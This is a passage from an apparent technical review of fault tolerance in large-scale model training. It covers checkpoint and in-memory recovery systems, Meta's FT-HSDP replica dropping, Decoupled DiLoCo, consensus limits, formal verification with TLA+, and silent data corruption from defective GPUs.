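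Both copies can still be lost if a machine and its neighbour fail together. Zhao and colleagues calculate a 99.5% chance that the copies in memory are enough over 12 hours with 2,000 servers. They assume that servers fail independently, so the real figure could be lower because a power cut can take down a whole rack at once. FFTrainer therefore also makes a complete save to storage at long intervals, for example every 500 steps.

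On 128 GPUs, FFTrainer cut recovery time from 994 seconds to 29. Most of this gain came from preparing the software in advance, not from checkpoints. The older system in the comparison spent 392 seconds creating a software environment on the new machine and 421 seconds installing the programs that training needed. Without these two steps, recovery time would still fall substantially, from 181 seconds to 22. A team that already prepares its machines should expect a gain closer to that.

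### Different storage for different failures

TierCheck keeps copies of a run's state in the server's own memory, in a neighbouring server's memory and in remote storage, and it loads from the fastest one that survived. A program crash leaves the server's memory intact. If the server breaks, its memory is lost but its neighbour's survives. A power cut can take out the whole rack, leaving only the copy in remote storage.

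Han and colleagues tested it on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion parameters. Recovery was 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as with earlier systems after a program crash, 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast after a server failure, and 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast after the loss of a rack.

TierCheck saves the full state only occasionally. In between, it saves compressed gradients, and after a crash it uses them to replay the optimizer's updates. For large arrays, it keeps only the largest 1% or so of the entries. Han and colleagues admit that the result isn't exact to the last bit, but still call the method equivalent to the normal optimizer. That seems generous, since dropping 99% of a gradient's entries is a bigger change than rounding. They found no loss of accuracy, but they tested this on a model with only 124 million parameters.

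### Spare machines and faster restarts

ByteRobust also keeps spare machines running with the training software already loaded. It estimates from past failures how many machines are likely to fail at once, and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares were enough. Restarting with these spares was up to 10.87 times as fast as sending the whole job back to the scheduler.

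Some restarts don't need new machines. Of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months, 17% were deliberate stops to change the code or data. ByteRobust keeps the same machines during these changes, so in the largest test a change took 65 seconds instead of 768.

ByteRobust has the strongest evidence from real use. It kept a three-month production run on 9,600 GPUs training effectively for up to 97% of the time. But this was not a controlled comparison, and Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs reached 95% to 97% with ordinary checkpoint recovery, though the two companies may count lost time differently. Carefully engineered checkpoint recovery seems to be enough at these sizes, but neither result shows what would happen on 100,000 GPUs.

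*PHOENIX* (2026) replaces a failed machine while the others keep their state. For a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 64 machines, recovery took about 30 seconds per failure. Restarting from a checkpoint took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost steps. The comparison is unfair to checkpointing, because the checkpointing system saved only every 2.9 hours. For saves that take 8.9 seconds and two failures in 2.4 days, Young's formula gives a save interval of about 23 minutes.

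### Recovering on the same hardware

Often the training program crashes but the GPU still works. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the weights and optimizer state in the GPU's memory after such a crash, so the run doesn't have to load a checkpoint or repeat completed steps.

Normally, a GPU frees a program's memory when the program ends. Leto gives the memory to a separate manager process. A second training process, the shadow, waits on the same GPU with its connections already set up. When a training process fails, the shadows on all the GPUs take over and attach to the existing memory.

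A memory fault may have caused the crash and made part of the state unreadable. Leto protects against this by keeping extra data in the server's main memory. A machine that has stored 3, 5 and their sum, 8, can recover a lost 3 by subtracting 5 from 8. Leto's code uses the same principle and can repair several lost pieces at once.

The crash may also have interrupted an optimizer update, leaving some parameters updated and others not. Leto updates the model in small chunks and records each one when it is finished. After a crash, each GPU restores the chunk it was working on and completes the step from there.

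Kim and colleagues tested Leto by causing a crash every ten minutes on clusters of up to 72 GPUs. Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint system and raised the share of productive time by up to 13.7 percentage points. They also report more than 95% productive time in a simulation of 131,072 GPUs.

Leto helps more when more failures leave the hardware usable, because it uses ordinary checkpoints for the rest. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same machines solved 22.7% of failures. Kim and colleagues cite another study, on 256 GPUs, where the figure was 73%. If all failures normally take equally long to recover from, and Leto cuts that time to a fifth for those it can handle, the average recovery time falls by 18% with ByteDance's figure and by 58% with the other.

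| System | Main method | Setting | Result in that setting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust | Copies on other servers, spare machines | 9,600 GPUs in production | Up to 97% effective training time | No controlled comparison for that figure |
| FFTrainer | Copies in a neighbour's memory, prepared software | 128 GPUs | Recovery in 29 seconds instead of 994 | Neighbours may fail together |
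| TierCheck | Three levels of storage | 16 GPUs | 1.3 to 6.9 times as fast | Replay is approximate |
| Leto | State stays on the GPU | Up to 72 GPUs | 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast | The hardware must still work |

The speedups aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own models, failures and competitors.

### What a restore guarantees

Suppose a run crashes at step 1,257 and its last complete checkpoint is from step 1,200. A correct restore returns every machine to its saved state from step 1,200, and training continues from there. The run loses only the 57 steps after the checkpoint.

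Kim and colleagues state a stronger guarantee for Leto. If the program is deterministic and receives the same batches, random numbers, starting state and settings, the model and its loss after every completed step are the same as in a run without failures. A checkpoint system can offer the same guarantee if it saves and restores everything exactly. The guarantee doesn't apply if the run resumes on a different number of GPUs, because the order of additions may change. TierCheck's replay and *LayerCheck*'s mixed steps don't provide this guarantee even on the same machines.

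Both guarantees assume that at least one complete copy survives, that the saving and loading code is correct, and that components fail only by crashing. Zhao and colleagues state this last assumption for FFTrainer.

A checkpoint system will restore a corrupted state just as it would a good one. If a faulty GPU damages the weights at step 1,000 and nobody notices until step 1,050, a system that saves every step and keeps only the latest copies will have replaced its last good one. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint because the newest may already contain the error.

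## Keeping a run going while machines are down

Meta estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs would lose ten minutes in every 18 if every GPU stopped whenever one failed. That would leave 44% of the time for training, before counting repeated work. *PHOENIX* puts the repeated work at nearly 17 minutes per failure if the run saves every 100 steps and each step takes 20 seconds. Saves would then be 33 minutes apart, so the next failure would usually come before the next save.

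Faster recovery would help. Kim and colleagues measured a recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, using copies in memory and prepared spare machines. They calculate that the same recovery time on 131,072 GPUs, with a failure every 14 minutes, would take up about 10.6% of the running time. But at Meta, just reconnecting 98,000 GPUs took about 200 seconds, so 88 seconds looks unachievable there for now. Meta's engineers decided to stop fewer machines instead.

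### Dropping one replica

Salpekar and colleagues built FT-HSDP (Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism). When a GPU fails, it removes only the replica that contains that GPU. They ran their largest test on 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four data-centre buildings. Each GPU has a counterpart in every other replica that holds the same part of the model. The replicas depend on one another only through the all-reduce that adds up their gradients, so 11 can continue while the twelfth restarts.

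With smaller replicas, each failure would remove less computing power from the run, but every replica has to hold the whole model and its optimizer state. Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise.

When a GPU fails, the system goes through these steps:

1. The other replicas wait for the missing data. After 60 seconds, the length of about three normal steps, they treat the silent replica as failed.
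2. In each surviving replica, one GPU acts as leader and asks the others whether they finished the all-reduce. If all of them did, they update their parameters. Otherwise they discard their gradients and retry the step. Nobody has to undo anything, because no GPU in that replica has changed its parameters yet.
3. The leaders agree on which replicas will take part in the next step. They do this through a consensus service, a group of servers that maintains a single agreed record.
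4. The survivors set up a new all-reduce without the failed replica and carry on.

The second step resembles two-phase commit, a standard protocol for making several databases either all apply a change or all drop it. FT-HSDP uses it only inside a replica, so different replicas can reach different decisions. Suppose Replica 0 fails during step 99, after Replica 1 has finished the all-reduce but before Replicas 2 and 3 have. Replica 1 moves on to step 100, and Replicas 2 and 3 have to catch up.

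Replica 1's sum already includes the gradients that Replicas 2 and 3 computed in step 99. If those replicas trained on the same texts again, the run would count the texts twice, which Meta's rules forbid. The program therefore has to mark the texts as used, even though two of the replicas never completed the step.

Meta also had to write its own all-reduce. NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, runs mostly on the GPU and requires a fixed list of participants. With an earlier prototype, the engineers had to restart every machine to change the list, which took several minutes. In the new version, CPUs manage connections and error handling, while GPUs move and add the numbers.

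The GPUs pass data around a ring. With three replicas, each GPU divides its gradient into three parts. In two rounds, the GPUs pass partial sums to their neighbours until each holds the complete sum of one part. They pass on these sums in two more rounds. Each GPU exchanges data with only two neighbours, which limits traffic between buildings. In Meta's tests with 16 participants, this method was as fast as NCCL.

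### Coming back with a zero gradient

At the start of each step, every replica reports the number of the step it is ready to train. Suppose Replicas 0, 1 and 2 report step 100, while Replica 3 has been offline and reports step 96. The first three train step 100. Replica 3 skips the steps it missed and copies the state from the end of step 99.

Each returning GPU gets this state directly from a healthy counterpart, which first copies it to its own server's main memory. The healthy replicas can run their forward and backward passes during the transfer, because it doesn't use the fast network that training needs and the state doesn't change until the optimizer update at the end of the step.

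In *HEAL* (Psistakis, Ocalan and colleagues, 2026), a server that returns to a data store receives only the updates it missed, because most records haven't changed. In training, nearly every parameter can change at every step, so it makes sense to copy everything to a returning machine.

Replica 3 now has the right state for the start of step 100 but hasn't trained on any data. It joins the all-reduce with a gradient of zero. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $s$ for the optimizer state, $g_i$ for the gradient from replica $i$, and $U$ for the optimizer. Every replica computes

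$$(\theta_{100},s_{100})=U(\theta_{99},\,s_{99},\;g_0+g_1+g_2+0).$$

All four replicas start from the same state and receive the same sum. If they perform the same arithmetic, they end in the same state, and from step 101 Replica 3 trains normally.

A smaller case has three replicas, one parameter equal to 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. Two replicas compute gradients of 2 and 4, and the returning one sends 0. The sum is 6, so plain gradient descent changes the parameter to $10-0.1\cdot 6=9.4$ on all three replicas. The returning replica's parameter changes too because it applies the sum, not its own gradient of 0.

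Many programs average gradients instead of adding them, so they need a divisor. Dividing by two gives 3, the average over the replicas that did any work, while dividing by three gives 2, as if the third replica had computed a gradient of zero. The replicas stay in agreement provided they all use the same divisor. If the returning replica divided by three and the others by two, its parameter would be 9.8 and theirs 9.7, and no error message would appear. A simple safeguard is to send a count along with each gradient. The all-reduce then adds $(2,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(0,0)$ to get $(6,2)$, and every replica divides 6 by 2.

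Dividing by two seems the better default, since it gives the gradient for the data the run actually used. With plain gradient descent, dividing by three has the same effect as dividing by two and cutting the learning rate by a third. Adam largely cancels any constant factor in the gradients, so the choice then matters mainly when the number of replicas changes.

Salpekar and colleagues added the gradients and adjusted the learning rate instead. They tried multiplying it by the share of replicas that were healthy and by the square root of that share, which generally worked better. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, these factors are 0.92 and 0.96.

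### Stalls and training time

In the test on 98,000 GPUs, the team killed one replica. All training stopped for about three minutes while the system detected the failure, dealt with it and repeated the step. A mechanism that prevents sudden changes in power use caused 45 seconds of this delay, and a bug that unnecessarily set up the all-reduce again caused another 45. Both delays were avoidable. When the replica came back, it delayed the others by another 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

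The measured stalls add up to about four minutes and 40 seconds. Meta's headline figure of three minutes, down from ten, is about right only if the team's fixes for the two avoidable problems work as expected. The team hasn't yet repeated the test.

To estimate effective training time, Salpekar and colleagues assume that a full repair still takes ten minutes, during which all replicas stop for three minutes and 11 of the 12 train for seven:

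$$\frac{8+7\times\frac{11}{12}}{18}=80\%.$$

Their paper prints 11/18, which would give 68%, but this is evidently a misprint for 11/12. The result depends more on the stall time and the failure rate. The last row below uses the failure rate from Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, scaled up to 100,000.

| Time between failures | Stall with FT-HSDP | Training time if everyone stops | Training time with FT-HSDP |
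|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 3 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 18 minutes | 4 minutes 40 seconds, as measured | 44% | 72% |
| 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 80% | 93% |

FT-HSDP wins in every row, but at the lower failure rate it gains 13 percentage points instead of 36.

The team could not afford to train several full-size models to see whether missing replicas make the result worse, so they used 256 GPUs to train smaller models, with three billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, there were two failures in 11,000 steps, and each removed three replicas for 4,000 steps. The loss and the scores on four evaluation sets fluctuated more than usual, but ended up indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run that processed the same number of tokens.

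This is encouraging, but the full-scale model was roughly a thousand times larger, and its failures would follow a different pattern. With a failure every 18 minutes, a replica would drop out about once every 54 steps and return about 30 steps later. In the harshest test, replicas were absent for much longer but left and returned far fewer times. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is open to question, and point out that labs routinely extrapolate from smaller models when choosing training settings.

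### Synchronizing less often

FT-HSDP still makes the healthy replicas wait for one another at every step. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets replicas work separately for longer. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for $H$ steps. The learners then exchange the changes in their parameters.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and two learners move it to 8 and 6. The decreases of 2 and 4 average 3, so simple averaging would set the shared parameter to 7. DiLoCo instead treats 3 as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer, which also uses earlier changes. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo reduces the number of synchronizations by a factor of about $H$, but the learners' work combines somewhat less well.

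The original DiLoCo still had to wait for every learner when it synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait. A separate program called the syncer runs on CPUs and holds the shared copy of the model, divided into 24 fragments. At each step it collects one fragment from the available learners, combines their versions and sends back the result. The learners keep training in the meantime. An absent learner gets a weight of zero, and in the simplest version the syncer divides the weighted sum of the learners' changes by the total weight of those present. If two learners with a weight of one each send changes of 2 and 4 while a third is absent, the syncer divides the sum by two and gets 3.

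To test this under extreme conditions, Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means one failure every 26 seconds across the system. They compared eight learners with a version of data parallelism that drops the affected machines but pauses the rest to reorganize. The learners spent 88% of their computing time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism. With 150,000 simulated chips, the gap was smaller: 98% compared with 88%.

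The real training used only on the order of a thousand chips, and the simulator determined which ones failed and when. The results don't clearly favor either method. A five-billion-parameter model scored about the same with both, averaging 69.8 against 69.7 on text tests and 58.6 against 59.4 on image tests. After further training, the DiLoCo model trained with failures scored lower than a data-parallel model trained without them on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4) but higher on mathematics (28.7 against 23.8).

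Synchronizing too loosely can also hurt model quality. In a test that mixed faster and slower chips, the average score on image tests was 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight learners before combining updates, but 25.7 when it waited for only one. Adding a short grace period for the slower learners raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

DiLoCo is especially useful when the machines are far apart. Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model at sites across the United States. Ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower over the same connections, though they had not tried to reserve extra bandwidth for it. The newest work also focuses on communication. *LACCO* (November 2026) lets learners start their next round of training while still exchanging results from the last one, without using outdated results.

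### What the run gives up

An undisturbed run has a simple specification. At every step, all replicas contribute their planned share of the data. With FT-HSDP, the update at step $t$ is

$$(\theta_{t+1},s_{t+1})=U\Big(\theta_t,\,s_t,\sum_{i\in S_t} g_i\Big),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of replicas that contributed to that step. Nobody knows this set in advance, because it depends on which machines fail and when. Two runs with the same code, data and starting parameters can therefore produce different models.

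| Method | After one GPU fails | Data in the next update | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint | Every GPU returns to the saved state | As planned | Identical |
| FT-HSDP | One replica drops out | The healthy replicas' share | Identical in every replica that is up to date |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One learner drops out | Whatever the available learners have processed | Different in each learner |

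Kim and colleagues insist on exact recovery because small disturbances can silently lead training to a different solution and are hard to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta accept a different solution if it performs equally well. Their position seems reasonable for model quality on the evidence so far, but it makes a run harder to audit. An auditor can't repeat the run and check that the results match without knowing which replicas took part in each step.

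Decoupled DiLoCo deals with this by recording an event tape, which lists when learners failed or returned, whose updates the syncer combined and when each learner received the result. Replaying the tape reproduces the run bit for bit. FT-HSDP could in principle do something similar by storing every $S_t$ and the position in the data, if its arithmetic is deterministic. An auditor could then check the run against a weaker but still precise specification: every update follows the formula for the recorded $S_t$, all up-to-date replicas agree, and every batch counts exactly once.

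Losing a replica also changes the execution plan, so a proof for 12 replicas does not cover 11. Because the replicas are interchangeable, 12 proofs would be enough, one for each possible number of working replicas. Engineers would have to prepare them in advance, since TrainVerify took eight hours to verify its largest Llama plan and the next failure may be minutes away. It would probably be easier to verify the plan inside one replica, then prove once that the all-reduce correctly adds gradients from any number of replicas.

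This works because FT-HSDP never changes the layout inside a replica. *ElasWave* (2025) instead redistributes the data and parts of the computation after a failure. It also manages the random numbers so that the run follows the same course as one without failures. This approach is closer to the original specification, but it allows many more layouts. Engineers would have to verify each new redistribution plan before using it, or verify the program that creates the plans.

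### Slow or dead

FT-HSDP declares a replica failed after 60 seconds of silence, but the replica may only be slow. *Dora and Dave* (Vaz, Matos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of distributed system. In a synchronous system, computation and messages have known time limits, so a machine that exceeds them must have failed. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so silence doesn't prove that a machine has failed, however long it lasts. A data centre is usually fast, but nobody can guarantee that a congested network will deliver a message within 60 seconds.

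In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol for an asynchronous system can guarantee that the machines will reach agreement if even one of them may crash. This result is known as the FLP theorem. They showed that some starting state leaves both decisions possible, and that from any such state, message delays can lead to another state that does too, even though every message eventually arrives. The machines may therefore never decide.

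Three replicas, one of them silent, illustrate the dilemma. If the other two wait for the silent one, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead, it may still be running and may have made a different decision.

Practical protocols get around the theorem by guaranteeing progress only while messages arrive reasonably quickly. They still guarantee that the machines never make conflicting decisions. In a training run, a consensus service should never record two different lists of participants for the same step. If the network is slow enough, the service may record no list, and the run waits.

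A timeout is acceptable as long as wrongly dropping a replica does no lasting damage. If a healthy replica freezes for 61 seconds, the others drop it. When it resumes, it reports an old step number, copies the current state and rejoins, so the run loses some time but stays correct.

A network fault can cause a dangerous failure called split-brain. Suppose a fault divides 12 replicas into two groups of six, and each group treats the other as crashed. If both continue training, they produce two different models. The replicas can avoid this by continuing only with permission from a service that never authorizes two groups at once. torchft, PyTorch's library for fault-tolerant training, uses frequent heartbeat messages and an agreed list of healthy workers for the same purpose.

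A shorter timeout would reduce the stall but cause more false alarms. Meta plans instead to use a diagnostic tool that looks for the GPU the others are waiting for. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

### Checking every order of events

Recovery protocols are short, but a machine can fail between any two steps, and testers can't try every combination of steps and failures on a real cluster. Engineers often check such protocols in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language. They describe the possible starting states and the steps each machine can take. A program called a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. If a state violates the specification, the checker shows the sequence of events that led to it.

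For FT-HSDP, one property to check would be that any two replicas $i$ and $j$ that have completed the same step hold the same state:

$$\mathrm{step}_i=\mathrm{step}_j\;\Rightarrow\;(\theta_i,s_i)=(\theta_j,s_j).$$

Other properties to verify would be that every batch counts exactly once and that two separate groups of replicas never both continue the run. Even a formal model with only three replicas and one crash would include the case where Replica 1 finishes step 99 before the others.

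Engineers have used TLA+ on similar problems. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes a specification of how a group of replicated servers coordinates its snapshots. The worry was that the main server might fail during a snapshot, and that new servers might join from snapshots whose creation depended on the same group.

The number of states grows too quickly, however, for exhaustive checking of a system with thousands of GPUs. *EPIC* (2026) describes an all-reduce in which network switches help to add the numbers. Its developers checked a small network in which each client sends three packets and at most one packet is lost. In the most demanding configuration, the model checker took 146 minutes on a 75-core machine to examine 439 million distinct states.

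Covering a system of any size requires a proof. The usual method is to find an inductive invariant, which works like the loop invariant in Hoare's division program. It must hold at the start, every possible step must preserve it, and it must imply the property people care about. The property often can't serve as the invariant by itself, because a step from some state where it holds can break it. In two-phase commit, for example, no machine may abort unless some machine has voted no or failed. This requirement holds in a state where the coordinator has ordered an abort for no reason but no machine has carried it out, and the next step can break it. The real protocol never reaches this state, but the invariant needs an extra condition to exclude it.

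Finding these conditions can take experts weeks or months. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help. When they prompted it for the whole invariant for two-phase commit, it failed 44 times. They then used a conventional algorithm to supply one bad state at a time, so the language model only had to generate a condition that excluded that state. This took 171 seconds and two calls to the language model. The method found invariants for all 29 protocols in the study, and the team used TLA+'s proof system to prove that these invariants hold for any number of machines.

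### From a correct protocol to correct code

A proof about a TLA+ model does not show that the program follows the model. *Smart Casual Verification* (2024) describes how Microsoft engineers used automated tests to check this for the consensus protocol behind one of the company's cloud services.

Two research projects from 2015 went further and proved running code correct. Microsoft's IronFleet used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The team proved that their programs follow a protocol and that the protocol meets a short specification. They also proved that the system eventually answers requests, assuming the network eventually delivers messages in time. The FLP theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Verdi, from the University of Washington, used the proof assistant Rocq. With Verdi, programmers prove a system correct under simple assumptions about failures,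 and a verified transformation then converts it into a system that tolerates harsher failures. The team used Verdi to verify Raft, a widely used consensus protocol.

Fonseca and colleagues found bugs outside the proved protocols of three systems, including IronFleet and Verdi. Some were in the kind of code that a training run would depend on after a crash. For example, Verdi's unproved code for storing data could lose a server's state if the server crashed while updating its snapshot. A team that verified FT-HSDP's catch-up protocol would need to check the code that reads and writes the training state just as carefully.

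As of December 2026, no machine-checked proof of a recovery protocol for model training appears to have been published, though proofs exist for related systems. In *OneBarrier*, Li (2026) used TLA+ to check crash-recovery protocols for ordinary server programs such as databases. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs about saving, interrupting and resuming workflow software, but no proof connects the formal model to the compiled program.

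Communication code is also difficult to verify. *DafnyMPI* (2025) lets programmers prove that programs exchanging messages never get stuck waiting for one another. It allows operations such as all-reduce only when no other messages are pending, but FT-HSDP runs its all-reduce during the backward pass, while other communication is under way. *VSS Challenge Problem* (2025) presents verifying the all-reduce code in MPICH, a long-established communication library, as a challenge even with a fixed set of participants.

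Meta relies on testing instead. Its engineers built an emulator that replaces the GPU work with simple stand-ins on CPUs, so they can run the control software at full scale without 100,000 GPUs. They found that agreeing on which replicas were healthy took nine seconds, and cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. The emulator is good at finding scaling problems like this one, but it tests only some of the possible orders of events. A TLA+ model of the same protocol would be small by current standards, and looks like the easiest way to check the rest.

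## Detecting wrong results from hardware that has not crashed

Recovery from checkpoints or replicas begins only when a machine stops. If a faulty GPU keeps running and returns wrong numbers, neither kind of recovery starts, and the next all-reduce can spread the error to every replica.

### How a chip returns a wrong answer

Most large computers protect their memory with error-correcting codes. The hardware stores a few extra bits with each value, which usually let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that these codes don't cover calculations. If a worn circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product without detecting an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre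 GPU, concludes that such errors get past otherwise robust hardware because its logic is unprotected.

The first large reports of this problem, Meta's *Silent data corruptions at scale* and Google's *Cores that don't count*, appeared in 2021 and covered CPUs, not GPUs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that individual chips can have defects that appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

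GPUs behave similarly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year in service. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal on the defective GPUs.

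A defective GPU can also give correct results nearly all the time. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 training runs of a small model on one such GPU with identical settings. The loss went wrong in only one run. If one run in 50 exposes a fault, an engineer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The team traced this fault to a matrix product whose correct value was about $-8.6\times10^{20}$. Rarely, and only when the inputs lay in certain ranges, the GPU returned almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. On another GPU, a single execution unit produced errors in matrix instructions but not in ordinary arithmetic.

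Lei and colleagues' detection system found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a run on 100,000 GPUs about every 19 hours. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one every week or two for its Gemini models. The rate can change. ByteDance had 13 of its incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the bad GPUs.

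### What engineers see

In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical trouble or silent corruption to seven servers, an average of about five per server. Each investigation took several hours to several days. The 32 parameters described earlier, which jumped by over ten million, were all in one expert of one layer, but most faults leave much less obvious evidence.

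Some hardware errors look like software bugs. At ByteDance, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed later, when an array had the wrong shape, and the error message pointed to a line of code that was correct.

In one case, engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, but not in the next two, and then spiked at different steps in several later runs. A bug in the code would normally have caused a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They eventually found a defective GPU.

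Many faults cause no visible trouble. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues describe, only three led to an observable failure such as an invalid loss.

### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The software was deterministic, so any difference between the two models came from the faulty hardware.

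To isolate the effect on a single step, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every update. Let $g$ be the correct gradient and $g'$ the faulty machine's. The relative error

$$\frac{\|g'-g\|}{\|g\|}$$

never exceeded 5.1% on any of the machines, and on most it stayed below 2%.

The team then let the errors accumulate. The loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then its weights began to drift too. Most of the models drifted at a similar rate, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a hardware error can push training onto a different path, after which the shape of the loss function mostly determines how quickly the paths separate.

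Drifting weights are weak evidence of a worse model, because changing the order of the training data also changes the weights. When the team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than did the answers of a model trained on the same data in a different order.

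On a reading-comprehension task, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%, while a model trained on one faulty machine scored zero because its loss had spiked near the end of training. Models trained on other machines had spikes earlier and recovered. A fault that has been harmless for weeks can therefore still ruin a model if it causes a spike just before the final checkpoint.

### Flipping bits on purpose

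Faulty machines are scarce and unpredictable, so other teams inject errors into healthy ones. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix instructions while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

The effect depends on which bit flips. A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and seven bits for its digits. For a gradient of $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than 1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by $2^{128}$, giving about $3\times10^{32}$. In the experiments, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss.

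Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, whereas errors in the backward pass went straight into the parameter updates. Gradient clipping usually limited the damage. It shrinks any gradient whose size exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$\tilde g=\frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\,g.$$

If an error makes $\|g\|$ infinite, however, the clipping factor $\tau/\|g\|$ becomes zero, and so does the whole gradient. In a large run, one bad replica could cancel a step's work on every machine, though Altenbernd and colleagues had only one GPU and did not test this. Without clipping, the damage can be permanent, because Adam divides each update by a running average of past gradient sizes, and once that average is infinite, the parameter stops changing.

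With a fault about every 100 steps, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended 10,000 steps with a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.26. Across the three models, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The team added a detector that looks for sudden changes in the size of the parameter updates and repeats the suspicious step. This brought the loss back to 3.26 and slowed training by about 1%. But the team turned off the faults during the repeated steps, while on real hardware faults can also occur during those steps.

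*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a model are most vulnerable. In attention, each position in a text has a query and a key, and how well one position's query matches another's key determines how much information passes between them. Errors in queries and keys caused little immediate change in the loss but the largest lasting damage. These errors redirect the model's attention without producing values of unusual size. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass raised the loss more at first, but the increase then faded.

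TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it looks for a machine where a layer changes the size of its data more than it does on the other machines. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. Scaling the loss changes the gradients' exponent bits. Without scaling, flipping the exponent bit worth 16 in a gradient of $2^{-20}$ multiplies the gradient by 65,536. With scaling, the same flip divides it by 65,536, and a gradient that is too small does much less harm than one that is too large.

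These protections made training take 1.65% longer on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.76% longer on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the harshest test, training broke down completely without them but ended within 0.001 of the normal loss with them. Xia and colleagues also tried Altenbernd and colleagues' detector on these models and measured a slowdown of 11% to 12%, compared with the 1% originally reported.

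TrainSDC's size check misses most small errors. With ten corrupted values, it detected 35% of the faults on the Llama model and 15% on the Qwen model. Computing queries and keys twice assumes that a fault won't produce the same wrong answer both times. That assumption is reasonable for faults caused by stray radiation but less so for those caused by a worn circuit, and every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU.

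### What small tests can't show

If each fault wasted 40 training steps and each step took 20 seconds, one fault a week would waste about 13 minutes, too little to justify building a detection system. But there are good reasons not to apply this figure to a frontier run.

The injected faults lasted at most five steps, while a defective GPU can stay in a run for weeks. Random bit flips also differ from real defects, which may affect only certain instructions and ranges of values. On one of ByteDance's GPUs, the errors were smaller than 0.001, and later calculations could easily hide them.

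Model size seems to matter too. An Amazon study of real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that invalid values appeared when training larger models, and that the damage depends strongly on how stable training is. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes when training from scratch, but they suspect their model was too small or their runs too short to produce any. In one ByteDance run on about 10,000 GPUs, a silent fault caused spikes in the loss and the gradient.

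Adding more replicas could reduce or worsen the effect of hardware errors. A moderate error from one replica matters less when thousands of other GPUs contribute correct gradients, but a single infinite value makes the sum unusable regardless of the number of replicas. A controlled experiment would train a frontier model twice, with and without a faulty GPU, but no lab is likely to pay for that.

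### Checking a product with sums

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in training, and a GPU can check it without repeating it. Consider

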